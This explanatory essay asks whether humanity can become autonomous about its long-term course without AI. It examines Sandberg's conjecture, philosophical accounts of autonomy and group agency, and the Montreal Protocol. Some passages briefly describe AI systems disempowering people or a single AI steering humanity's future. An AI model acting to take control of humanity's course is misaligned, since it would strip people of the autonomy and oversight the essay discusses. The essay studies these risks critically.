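# Can humanity reflect on its future and choose its course without AI?

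## What is being asked, and what counts as "without AI"?

Humanity is autonomous to the degree that its long-term course follows from its own shared thinking about where it wants to go. Philosophers have asked for centuries what makes a single person autonomous. The same question about the whole species is newer and comes mostly from research on existential risk, the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers in that field often write about humanity as one actor, which can be prudent or reckless. If humanity is or could become such an actor, it makes sense to ask whether it can choose its course and what it would need to do so. One suggestion is that it would need artificial intelligence.

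### Sandberg's conjecture

*Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025), by the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg, asks whether a whole civilisation can have virtues, as a person can, and concludes that in principle it can. Its last pages consider how humanity might acquire them, and suggest that it could do so by becoming more autonomous. To be autonomous about its course, humanity would need worldwide coordination through which it could reflect on its aims and then act on the result. Humanity has little of this autonomy now, though far more than it had a few centuries ago, and Sandberg thinks it may be slowly gaining more as discussion and coordination spread across borders.

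None of this requires a world government. Sandberg denies that autonomy depends on a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A person with conflicting impulses can still be autonomous, so humanity might be too, even if its parts are in conflict.

AI already complements people, and sometimes replaces them, in the systems that coordinate human activity. Sandberg thinks it might extend coordination far enough to make humanity autonomous. He also writes that "humanity on its own might be unable to be autonomous", though he notes that this "has not been proven". In that case, AI would have to be "meaningfully part of the authentic human reflection". He calls this a deeper form of AI alignment, a term that usually means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.

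Someone can accept that AI might help humanity become autonomous and still think humanity could manage without it. Sandberg presents the claim that humanity needs AI as a conjecture, stated in one sentence with a citation, and gives no separate argument for it in the paper.

The conjecture is also in slight tension with an earlier part of the same paper, where Sandberg names loss of autonomy as one of the key threats from AI. Humanity could lose practical autonomy if technology that runs itself takes power out of human hands and endangers survival or flourishing. It could also lose moral autonomy, and with it values or capacities that matter a great deal in some ethical theories. The same technology therefore threatens humanity's autonomy and may also supply the part that is missing. These claims are compatible, because an AI that takes part in human reflection differs from one that pushes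 it aside, but they mean that the conjecture doesn't support just any kind of AI.

In both places the paper cites *Law, Liberty, Leviathan*, a book by Holm, Sandberg and Fisher that it lists as forthcoming from Stockholm University Press. Two talks cover much of the same material. In *Serf's up*, a research seminar, Sandberg (2023) started from failures of global coordination, such as wars, famines and pandemics. Thomas Hobbes's remedy in the seventeenth century was the Leviathan, a sovereign strong enough to make everyone keep the peace, and Bostrom's singleton descends from that idea. Sandberg argues that law already does much of this job. It makes other people's behaviour regular enough that cooperating with them is worthwhile, and no single ruler has to think everything through. He calls law a "natural intelligence singleton" and means it literally. In his view, each society lives inside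 an artificial system of collective thinking that solves problems too hard for its members individually.

In the other talk, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, which has almost the same title as the book, Sandberg presented what he calls the continuity thesis: if customs and institutions can extend human thinking, then software can too, and AI especially. Societies would coordinate much better, but they might stop needing people who think and choose for themselves. Individual autonomy, until now essential to producing material welfare, would then become optional. In the earlier seminar, Sandberg had described two ways this could happen. AI systems might disempower people without anyone intending it, or people might find it rational to hand over their autonomy, which he calls "the serfdom conclusion".

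The book's subtitle is about the autonomy of individuals, while the conjecture is about the autonomy of humanity, and one could increase as the other decreases. For example, AI could coordinate people so well that humanity acts almost as one, while individuals decide very little. The argument about law suggests a mechanism for the conjecture, by which AI could extend coordination beyond its present reach. As Sandberg summarises it, the argument leaves open whether better law could extend coordination as far.

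### The terms

In collective reflection, a group examines its aims and reasons together and can change its course as a result. A market may make a whole country richer through the balance of many separate choices, but, as Sandberg points out, the traders need not have reflected on that result or wanted it. A debating society does reflect together, but it doesn't meet the definition either if its conclusions never change what anyone does.

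A group agent is a group organised so that it forms its own judgements and aims and acts on them. A company with a board is an everyday example, but passengers waiting on a railway platform are not a group agent. The idea makes many people uneasy. In *The Handover*, a history of states and corporations as artificial agents, Runciman (2023) warned that people who wanted to silence individuals have regularly made use of talk about group minds. He still found it hard to explain how modern states and corporations work without granting them some capacities that do not reduce to their members' thoughts and actions. A group agent need not be conscious. Sandberg thinks a civilisation probably has no experiences of its own, but he does not think this settles whether it can be an agent.

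Control is closely related to autonomy. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. They treat it as a matter of degree, and as something groups as well as individuals can have. On their account, a group that cannot come together to choose goals has already lost control, however capable it is of carrying goals out. This fits humanity's situation rather well, since humanity has plenty of power but not much of a procedure for deciding what to use it for.

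Autonomy, in the sense used here, requires more than control. If a small ruling group set goals for the whole species and achieved them all, it would control humanity's course, but that course would not follow from humanity's own reflection. A very good future would not count as autonomy either if it came about through luck or market forces.

### When an obstacle shows a need for AI

The negative answer is that humanity cannot become autonomous about its course without AI. Unaided humanity means people with their institutions and tools but without AI. People usually argue for the negative answer by pointing to an obstacle that stops humans from reflecting or acting together. There are many such obstacles, but most are weak evidence that AI is needed. An obstacle supports the need for AI only if it would stop people under every arrangement open to unaided humanity and AI could remove it.

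Elected politicians' failure to plan past the next election is a real obstacle, but it doesn't show that humanity needs AI to choose its course. The obstacle comes from one way of choosing governments. Longer terms or a second chamber with a duty to future generations might reduce it without AI.

Suppose that a sound judgement about humanity's course required a single reasoner to take in more material than anyone can read in a lifetime, and that dividing the reading among many people lost something essential. Institutions could not solve this problem, but a machine that could take in the material and judge it well would. If the premises are true, the argument succeeds. A critic would first challenge the premise about dividing the reading, since institutions are good at dividing work.

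Humanity might also fail because people disagree so deeply about what matters that no amount of shared thinking would bring them to a common aim. That disagreement might limit every human arrangement, but it is far from clear that AI would remove it, at least without overriding some people. If it remained, humanity could not become autonomous with or without AI. The answer to the question would then be no, but this would not show that humanity needs AI.

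The word "every" makes the test demanding, because it includes arrangements that exist only on paper or in small trials. Sandberg (2014), in *Smarter policymaking through improved collective cognition?*, described policymaking as a kind of collective thinking that suffers from information bottlenecks and groupthink. His remedies included crowdsourcing, systems that track contributors' reputations, and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so the price works as a forecast. He also listed weaknesses of such tools, including noise, polarisation and cascades in which people copy one another. These tools all run on computers, but none has to involve AI. Anyone who argues that humanity cannot reflect well enough without AI therefore has to consider these tools at their best, as well as existing parliaments and summits.

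A defender of the negative answer might reply that this is unfair, since nobody can survey every possible arrangement. The objection has some force, but "open to" limits the demand to arrangements that people could actually reach and sustain. A constitution that would work only if everyone were perfectly virtuous is therefore not a counterexample. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so "cannot become autonomous" has to mean "cannot get past a certain level". The negative answer is easy to believe if that level is set high enough, but humanity may already have passed a lower one.

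### Thinking with institutions and instruments

Sandberg's phrase "on its own" is less clear than it sounds, because people have never done their thinking with brains alone. Extended cognition is the view that things outside the head can be parts of thinking. Its defenders usually base it on a parity principle, which says that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job we would call thinking had it happened inside. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this view in 1998 with the example of a man with memory loss who writes in a notebook what other people would remember.

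Sandberg applies the view to groups. One of his examples, from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, is the navigation of a naval ship, which no one aboard could do alone. Some of the crew sight landmarks, others record the bearings and plot them on a chart, and finding the ship's position depends on all of them, along with the chart and instruments. He also draws on the philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Anthony Crisafi, who call institutions that extend their members' thinking "mental institutions". A court is a natural example, since a judge reasons with precedents, statutes and rules of evidence that other people worked out over centuries, and could hardly reach a legal judgement without them.

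The human system is therefore already partly non-human. Sandberg makes this point when stating the conjecture, noting that institutions, states and markets are a major part of how humanity coordinates and that AI joins them. Runciman regards the state and the corporation as artificial agents that people built to escape their own limitations, and AI as a later agent of the same kind. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models resemble writing, markets and bureaucracies, because all of these condense what many people know into a simplified form that others can use. A price, for example, condenses knowledge about the conditions of production. Condensing loses information, sometimes with bad results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables, paid little attention to housing,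 and missed the instability that led to the crisis.

These works agree that AI has forerunners but disagree about what it is. Runciman stresses agency, while Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are agents at all and compare them to library catalogues. That denial has become less plausible because AI systems can now do things a catalogue cannot. Sandberg reports in *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future") that by November 2026 they could carry out whole programming projects, including testing.

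Humanity may already think with courts, charts and markets, but these older aids stop working when people stop thinking. That is the best reason to treat needing AI as more remarkable than needing writing. A court can't decide anything without judges, lawyers and witnesses, and a market has no prices without buyers and sellers. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that cultural and social technologies would have no effect without individuals who can form new beliefs and aims. Sandberg worries about AI systems that think independently of humans, and Runciman remarks that states and corporations have so far always depended to some extent on the people who make them up, but that thinking machines may change this. So even someone who fully accepts extended cognition has reason to distinguish AI from earlier aids, though it is hard to say where to draw the line.

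### Four ways to draw the line

Lawyers have had to draw a line between what is AI and what isn't for practical purposes, and they left it flexible. The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", as quoted by the law firm Orrick in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). Autonomy here means only that a machine can work without a person directing each step. The European Commission gives no exhaustive list of AI systems in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) because it considers them too varied. Officials are to look at each system's characteristics rather than apply the definition mechanically.

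"Without AI" could mean at least four things: no computers, no machine learning, no general-purpose language models, or AI used as an instrument but never as a participant. Machine learning means fitting a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A general-purpose language model learns from a vast body of text and can then do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for.

Climate research shows how much the answer depends on what counts as "without AI". In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out by hand that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet. A modern climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of cells and computes, step by step, how heat, air and water move between them. People could not do these calculations by hand quickly enough for the results to be useful. Such models consist mostly of physical equations written by scientists,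 though some newer ones use machine learning for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. Researchers can then ask a language model to summarise the findings, and a state could conceivably send an AI agent built on a language model to negotiate emission cuts.

| What "without AI" means | Climate model made of physical equations | Climate model with machine-learned parts | Language model that summarises the research | AI agent that negotiates for a state |
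|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| No machine learning | allowed | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| No general-purpose language models | allowed | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| AI as instrument, not participant | allowed | allowed | allowed if people judge the result | ruled out |

"Without AI" should still allow ordinary computers, because excluding them would make a negative answer too easy to reach. Without computers, humanity would know, as Arrhenius did, that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but would have very little idea how that would affect rainfall in a particular region fifty years later. It might well be unable to choose its course sensibly. But this would show a need for fast arithmetic, which people have had since the mid-twentieth century, and Sandberg's conjecture is plainly about something else.

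Excluding machine learning has a different drawback. For decades, banks have used it to catch card fraud and postal services have used it to read addresses. Hardly anyone would say that these programs take part in humanity's reflection, yet under this definition most large institutions that use them would not count as unaided.

The distinction between instrument and participant comes closest to what Sandberg wrote, because the conjecture is about AI as part of the reflection. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defends the distinction on other grounds. It separates "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, from "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's behalf, and recommends prioritising tool AI. It draws on the social critic Ivan Illich's contrast between tools that a user controls and tools that create dependence.

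The distinction between AI as an instrument and AI as a participant is hard to apply in practice. Suppose ten thousand citizens write to an assembly about the long-term future, and a language model summarizes their letters in five pages. The members read the summary, argue and vote. The model was nominally an instrument, but it determined which of the citizens' arguments the members saw, and a human secretary with that much influence would count as a participant. Anyone who adopts the distinction has to decide such cases first, and so has to take a position in a separate dispute over whether a choice made with AI's help is still humanity's own.

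The most workable default is therefore to define "without AI" as without general-purpose language models, the agents built on them, or any later systems of similar generality. "Unaided humanity" still has computers, climate models, prediction markets and narrow machine learning. This definition is workable because one can usually find out whether someone used a language model. It also allows nearly all of recorded history to be used as evidence, since such models came into wide use only in the early 2020s. Every treaty, constitution and citizens' assembly before then shows something about what people can do without AI.

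Under the default, the programs that rank social media posts count as part of unaided humanity because they use a narrow kind of machine learning, even though they help decide what very large numbers of people read and argue about. Anyone who blames these programs for the poor state of public discussion can fairly say that they handicap "unaided" humanity. In terms of the two-part test, the handicap is removable, because people could regulate the programs or switch them off.

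It is becoming harder to observe people thinking without AI, and this is happening fastest in the companies that build it. At Anthropic, AI led 1 per cent of research projects in January 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to company figures that Sandberg cites in his November essay. He cautions that the results may not be much better, because it is easy to produce a lot of inefficient code. Anthropic has strong reasons to adopt its own products early, so the figures do not indicate how much voters or ministries rely on AI. They do show that an organisation can go from using AI in its thinking to letting AI lead a good part of it within eight months. Where the same thing happens in government departments and universities, any comparison with unaided humanity will have to rely on old records or on groups that deliberately go without AI. A citizens' panel that met in 2027 would count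 as unaided only if its organisers had kept language models out of both the briefing papers and the meetings.

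## What would it take for humanity to count as autonomous?

A colony that demands autonomy wants outsiders to stop ruling it. Humanity already has this political autonomy, because nobody outside the species rules it. The doubt about whether humanity can choose its long-term course is closer to the doubt people have about whether they control their own lives. Someone whom nobody rules can still spend her life acting on a craving she would rather not have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), brainwashing and addiction are philosophers' favourite examples of threats to autonomy.

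### Autonomy in a single person

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting to have a certain desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be rid of that desire. Frankfurt cared most about a person's wishes about which of her desires should move her to act. Course notes from Pomona College compare two drug addicts from his paper. The unwilling addict wishes that his craving would not move him, and takes the drug against his own will. The wanton addict has never asked himself whether he wants to want the drug. He may have conflicting urges, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, which he thought both addicts lacked, and other philosophers later adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

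Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy, in the version quoted in *Respect for Autonomy*, as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. He at first also required people to identify with the desires they act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped this requirement, partly because people have many traits that are plainly their own but that they don't approve of.

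But reflection can itself go wrong. If others have manipulated someone, her judgements about her desires may be as distorted as the desires themselves. Checking those judgements against higher-order ones does not solve the problem, because those may be distorted too.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman responds by asking how a person came to be as she is. He imagines a woman who remains a devoted revolutionary only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to it. The test is whether she would reject the devotion itself, not just its history, since a man may think his upbringing too strict and still accept the character it gave him. Christman adds that her reflection must be free from distortion by intimidation or by schooling that prevents people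 from asking questions. A person must also be able to change what she rejects, so an addict who understands his addiction perfectly but cannot stop is not autonomous.

These cases have rough counterparts at the scale of humanity. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas give one in *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history. Many people's separate preferences for meat, working through markets, have created factory farming, which many people find morally repugnant. If humanity had considered factory farming together, rejected it and failed to stop it, humanity would resemble the unwilling addict. It is closer to the wanton, because it has never really considered the question together.

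### From persons to groups

A group has to organise itself before it can act as a group. Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that any agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on the world accordingly. In their joint theory of group agency, List and Philip Pettit hold that firms and states can meet these conditions. List's main reason is that nobody can make sense of what such bodies do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. By contrast, treating the pedestrians on a street as one body with beliefs and goals wouldn't help explain what they do.

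Humanity could act together and still not count as autonomous. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A club or a company has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, which Pettit likens to a plan for making plans. Humanity at present looks more like the people on the beach. States sometimes cooperate against a danger, but when a new one arises they often have to negotiate again over who will do what.

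A group can be an agent without being autonomous. Pettit requires members to go along with their group knowingly, but not necessarily willingly, so workers who would otherwise starve can still be members of a corporation. A world empire on similar terms might be a formidable group agent even if a few rulers' aims determined its course. A company would also be a group agent, but a corporate version of Frankfurt's wanton, if it adapted skilfully to every change in its market without anyone in it ever considering whether profit is worth pursuing.

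Margaret Gilbert's theory of the "plural subject" gives more weight to what members commit themselves to. Gilbert argues that when teammates say "We want to win", they express a joint commitment to pursue the goal "as a body", not just their individual wishes to win. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment* explains that such a commitment arises when each member openly expresses readiness to be committed in this way. Gilbert applies the idea both to two people painting a room and to large populations that support political institutions over long periods.

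Extending it to everyone alive is harder, because most people have never expressed readiness to pursue anything as humanity. Sandberg thinks a collective subject may form without explicit agreement. If explicit agreement were required, human civilisation presumably could not be a collective subject, since nobody can opt out. He also thinks it helps if people know they are taking part in a joint human endeavour, because they can then reflect on it.

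David Copp uses "autonomy" in another sense. His collective autonomy thesis, as Sandberg reports it, is that a collective can be morally responsible even if none of its members is. Suppose a railway's rules divide the inspection of trains among several departments, and every employee does his part properly, yet nobody checks the brakes. Injured passengers might reasonably blame the railway, although each employee has a good excuse. An individualist would try to hold whoever wrote the rules responsible. Kirk Ludwig, in *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents* (2007), called Copp's argument clever and novel but did not accept it. David Botting's *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* defends Copp by reading him as claiming only a fairly weak autonomy for collectives, which leaves ordinary ideas about individual responsibility intact.

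Humanity already acts independently of its members. Sandberg himself points out that hardly anyone wants climate change and that no individual could cause it. But when a group's conduct has little to do with what its members think, more independence from them makes it less autonomous in the sense that matters here.

Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, holds that an individual is autonomous only if she governs her life by her values, even though she might have no values if her society had not shaped them. So humanity can be autonomous even if history, markets or technology shaped its values, but only if people would still accept those values after learning where they came from.

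### Reflection that can steer

In Sandberg's own account, humanity would have to reflect on its goals in an integrated way, its reflection would have to control what it does, and deeply held values would have to guide both. The more reliably this happened, the more autonomous humanity would be. To show how a civilisation can act on pooled understanding, he describes how civilisation became greener. No single person or office did all the thinking. Individual scientists noticed environmental risks, activists and intellectuals made them a public concern, and national and international bodies discussed them and responded with laws and treaties.

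Such a process involves constant quarrels. Sandberg's comparison with a person who has conflicting impulses suggests that these quarrels need not rule out autonomy. Christman writes that everyone has some inner conflict, and that accepting it with a little irony may be healthy. On his theory, however, alienation, or wanting to reject a part of oneself and resist its effects, does undermine autonomy. List similarly allows that a state can be an agent while its members struggle over its direction.

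By this standard, a world that argued for years about emissions and then kept to a compromise could be autonomous. But if every government wanted an arms race to end and none could end it, the world would be in the position of the unwilling addict. Conflict matters when it prevents a group from making decisions or keeping to them.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas start from history instead of psychology. They think blind forces such as geology, biological evolution and the imitation of customs that seemed to work explain most of the past. Humans can look ahead, but they are good at steering only on small and medium scales. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, does not seem especially close to what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas define "deliberate steering" as effort on behalf of large-scale preferences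 that is farsighted enough to anticipate how future forces will interact. Their "choice transition" is the point at which such steering becomes strong enough to govern which new forces gain influence.

An agent or coalition with sufficient power could bring this about if it understood new forces well enough to shape them, cared significantly about long-term consequences, and coordinated well enough to carry out what it thought good. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think today's world falls far short on all three. They agree with Sandberg that a single chooser is unnecessary. People with diverse preferences could make most decisions separately, as long as they could see disruptive developments coming and act together to avoid them. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters would qualify.

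An immortal dictator or a single AI system steering the future would also count as a choice transition, because the term covers steering by anyone and for any purpose. A choice transition could therefore happen without making humanity autonomous, and it could destroy whatever autonomy humanity had, since its effects would probably be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas cite C. S. Lewis's fear, in *The Abolition of Man*, of a generation with the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased. The descendants might inherit wonderful machines, but the earlier generation would already have decided how they would use them.

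The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis considered the ability to question one's own laws the core of autonomy. In *The Imaginary Institution of Society* (1975) and later essays, he argued that every society creates its own institutions, but that most attribute them to gods, ancestors, nature or the laws of history. He called such societies heteronomous, meaning that they take their law from something other than themselves. An autonomous society knows that it made its laws and can therefore ask whether they are good.

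Castoriadis's main ancient example was democratic Athens, where decrees recorded that a measure had seemed good to the council and the people. A citizen could prosecute someone for proposing an unlawful decree, even after the assembly had passed it. Athens kept slaves and excluded women from politics, so its self-questioning was severely limited. Today the claim that nobody can stop technology may serve the purpose gods once did, by placing a human arrangement beyond question. This criticism holds only if the claim is false.

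### Four conditions

Most of what these theories require of humanity fits into four conditions:

1. Shared reflection: people examine their common aims and reasons together, with reasonably accurate information and without intimidation or manipulation.
2. A collective judgement: they reach a conclusion that counts as the group's, even if some of them disagree with it.
3. Power to act on it: the conclusion changes what the group does.
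4. Ability to revise it: the group, including its later generations, can reopen the conclusion and change course again.

Foresight is part of shared reflection, because people cannot judge a course without some idea of where it leads. Concern for the long term is not a condition of autonomy, although Cotton-Barratt and Douglas require it for steering. If humanity thought carefully about the distant future and decided to leave nearly all of it to its descendants, the choice might be unwise but would still be humanity's own. Deeply held values do not need a separate condition either, because Christman's test can serve the same purpose. Under that test, a judgement is not humanity's own if people would disavow it on learning that it rested on threats or forged evidence.

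Each condition comes in degrees, but having a lot of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, excellent debates are of little use if humanity cannot act on their conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which few or none attain. It would be unreasonable to demand ideal autonomy of humanity when hardly any individual has it. A fairer threshold is that humanity can usually notice when it is heading somewhere it doesn't want to go and do something about it, as an ordinary adult can in her own life.

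| Condition | A market | A well-run state | Today's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reflection | Not required | Parliament, press, public inquiries | Substantial in places, poorly connected |
| Collective judgement | None | Laws and election results | Rare, and usually on a single issue |
| Power to act on it | Large effects, but no judgement behind them | Strong at home, limited abroad | Weak when powerful states refuse |
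| Ability to revise it | Prices adjust, aims go unexamined | Elections, repeal, constitutional amendment | Possible but slow, and some damage is permanent |

Good results are not enough to make humanity autonomous. Traders in a market, for example, can make everyone richer without aiming to. Some philosophers judge groups by their behaviour alone and could still call such a market virtuous, but those who also require the right motives could not. Autonomy requires something like the right motives, because it depends on where humanity's course comes from. Sandberg leaves open that a market whose traders had different motives might qualify.

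A well-run state can meet all four conditions reasonably well. It may spend years arguing about pensions, pass a reform over the objections of a large minority, pay the new pensions on time and amend the law a decade later. Its autonomy is weaker wherever the outcome depends on other states, as with war or the climate.

Sandberg argues that humanity as a whole is weakest in its power to act. In his view, existing institutions allow humanity to reflect, but the semi-anarchic state system leaves them with too little control over what it does. The United Nations General Assembly, for instance, can debate almost anything, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. Sandberg also lists global bodies and agreements that have sometimes achieved worldwide change, such as the International Court of Justice and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and takes them as signs that humanity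 could become more autonomous.

### Does history leave people a choice?

Humanity could not choose its course if laws of history fixed it. In 1872 the writer Winwood Reade called man a free agent as an individual but "as a species the offspring of necessity". Theories of historical cycles or inevitable collapse rest on a similar idea, which Sandberg explains through what physicists call scale separation. The molecules in a gas collide in complicated ways, but physicists can predict how its pressure and temperature respond to changes around it without following each molecule. If societies worked like this, no amount of deliberation would change the larger pattern.

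Sandberg replies with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Ideas change history, and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it, so nobody can know where history is going. In physics terms, scale separation sometimes fails. An earthquake probably starts when one grain of crystal slips under strain and sets others moving. The distribution of earthquake sizes is very regular, but tiny events determine when a particular earthquake comes and how large it is.

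Sandberg's human example is the Bretton Woods meeting of 1944, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the global reserve currency. The result depended on who attended, what ideas they brought and a fair number of accidents.

This is a good reply to the claim that individual actions never affect the larger pattern, but it does not show that humanity can direct that pattern through reflection. Earthquakes are also unpredictable, and we don't call them autonomous. Sandberg considers a version of this worry, that world affairs might be just a collection of unpredictable actions, and replies that institutions make behaviour regular enough for people to coordinate.

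Bretton Woods is better evidence than the earthquake, because the delegates argued about aims and then created institutions to pursue them. But they were only several hundred people deciding for a large part of the world. A weaker form of the objection also still holds, because some pressures, especially competition, may push societies in the same direction whatever ideas they have.

### Is humanity an agent at all?

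According to Tampere University's *What group is an entity with a moral duty* (2019), the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that humanity cannot be responsible for climate change because it lacks the decision structure that makes states and businesses agents. List's test supports her, because historians explain wars and treaties by the aims of states, parties and firms, and would seldom explain more by adding humanity as another agent. If humanity is not an agent, it may seem that it cannot be autonomous.

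Collins is probably right about the present, and Sandberg concedes that humanity may lack the structure for full autonomy now. But decision structures can form over time. In 1810 there was no single German state, so the Germans as a body could not sign or break a treaty. They could from 1871, when the German Empire was founded, largely through Prussia's wars. A world state that arose by conquest would also have a decision structure, but it would fail Christman's test if people disavowed it because of how it began.

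Humanity might also become more autonomous without becoming a single agent. Suppose governments, scientists and the public in most countries argued about a dangerous technology for ten years and reached the same conclusion. Those countries then each passed their own law and met every decade to review the results. No world body would have beliefs or goals of its own, yet humanity's course would follow from shared reflection. Even a strict individualist could accept this description, since it mentions only people and their institutions.

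The case is easy because everyone reaches the same conclusion. When people disagree, they need some way to combine their conclusions, and a theorem by List and Pettit shows that even methods that look reasonable can produce a contradictory result.

### Whose values count as humanity's?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp accused existential risk research of relying on values that most people do not share. They argued that the field's dominant approach, held by a small and unrepresentative group of scholars, combined utilitarian ethics and a strong priority for the far future with hopes of transforming humanity through technology. An influential definition of existential risk counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as a catastrophe alongside extinction. Anyone who uses this definition to say what "humanity" must avoid has already decided on humanity's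 behalf that it should pursue advanced technology.

Sandberg's paper runs into this danger. On the Aristotelian view, he writes, a virtuous civilisation needs some idea of its ultimate good, and he suggests that this could simply be the sum of the good within it, such as the wellbeing of its inhabitants. This may be correct, but if humanity is to reflect on its aims, philosophers can't settle them in advance. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats humanity as a group agent "comprising all of us over all time". Most members of that group are dead or not yet born, so they cannot object to what others say in their name.

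The four conditions offer some protection because they let people check a claim that "humanity decided" by asking who took part, who could refuse and whether those who lost can reopen the matter. Experts who announce humanity's goals after talking only to one another fail at shared reflection, however good the goals are.

But the conditions favour open argument over revealed law and settled tradition, and a devout community may see the permanent right to question everything as a loss. Christman describes a similar problem in a couple. A woman announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of their relationship. Even if she is now more committed than ever, her partner may be shocked and their bond shaken.

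Communities may have similar reasons to leave some commitments unquestioned. One could still count them as autonomous as long as their members remain able to question those commitments if they want to. This condition is harder to apply to people who were brought up never to question them. Christman would not count their acceptance as autonomous if their education had severely limited their chances to raise questions, but they might reply that they were never asked whether they accept his test.

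## Has humanity ever changed course through shared reflection?

Several times, people across most of the world have given up a profitable practice after a long argument. The two largest cases are the end of legal slavery and the withdrawal of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Both happened before language models existed, so they are evidence about what humanity can do without AI. Historians and economists disagree about how much the arguments contributed, since money, power and luck also played a part.

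### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that industry once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they were cheap, stable and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could break down ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it shields living things from ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced that target with a complete ban.

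Sandberg cites the protocol as a case where coordination achieved global change, and it meets the four conditions unusually well. Scientists, officials, firms and campaigners argued over the evidence in public, negotiators turned the argument into a written judgement, and governments acted on it. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. The signatories also showed foresight. Scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985 but did not firmly trace it to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing.

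Governments have since corrected a problem with their own solution. Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the planet, so in 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase HFCs down. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 164 parties had ratified it by September 2025, and it should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

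Sceptics think the protocol succeeded because it required little of countries. In the economist Scott Barrett's models, countries make environmental agreements only when cooperating takes little sacrifice, so a treaty can't make them do much more than they would have done alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives and that the treaty was largely in their interest.

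Some early cuts in CFC use were cheap. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, when pump-action sprays could easily replace aerosol cans, and many other users needed fewer CFCs if they recycled them. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was harder. Manufacturers had started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, but stopped around 1981 because they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

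Dugoua tested whether the substitutes came before the treaty or because of it. She counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987 there were few documents about the substitutes and no upward trend. Patents then rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison chemicals. When the substitutes were instead compared with a weighted mix of chemicals, the increases were smaller, at about 135 and 180 per cent.

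Patents rose gradually after the signing, whereas they should have jumped at once if firms had been keeping finished inventions secret until then. Shoppers' fears are also an unlikely explanation, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that were not used in consumer appliances. Patents are a rough measure of invention, and the two methods give very different estimates of the effect, but both suggest that the treaty pushed firms to do the research that made later, stricter targets affordable.

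Industry's interests still mattered. The treaty put competing firms under the same limits and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so firms that complied did not have to fear rivals that didn't. But negotiators had designed those rules as part of the shared reflection.

Luck also helped. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the agreement, perhaps because he had twice had skin cancers removed. Britain, the main opponent of controls in Europe, had also just given up the presidency of the European Community. A judgement can still be humanity's own even if it needed luck to prevail, but people can't rely on such luck.

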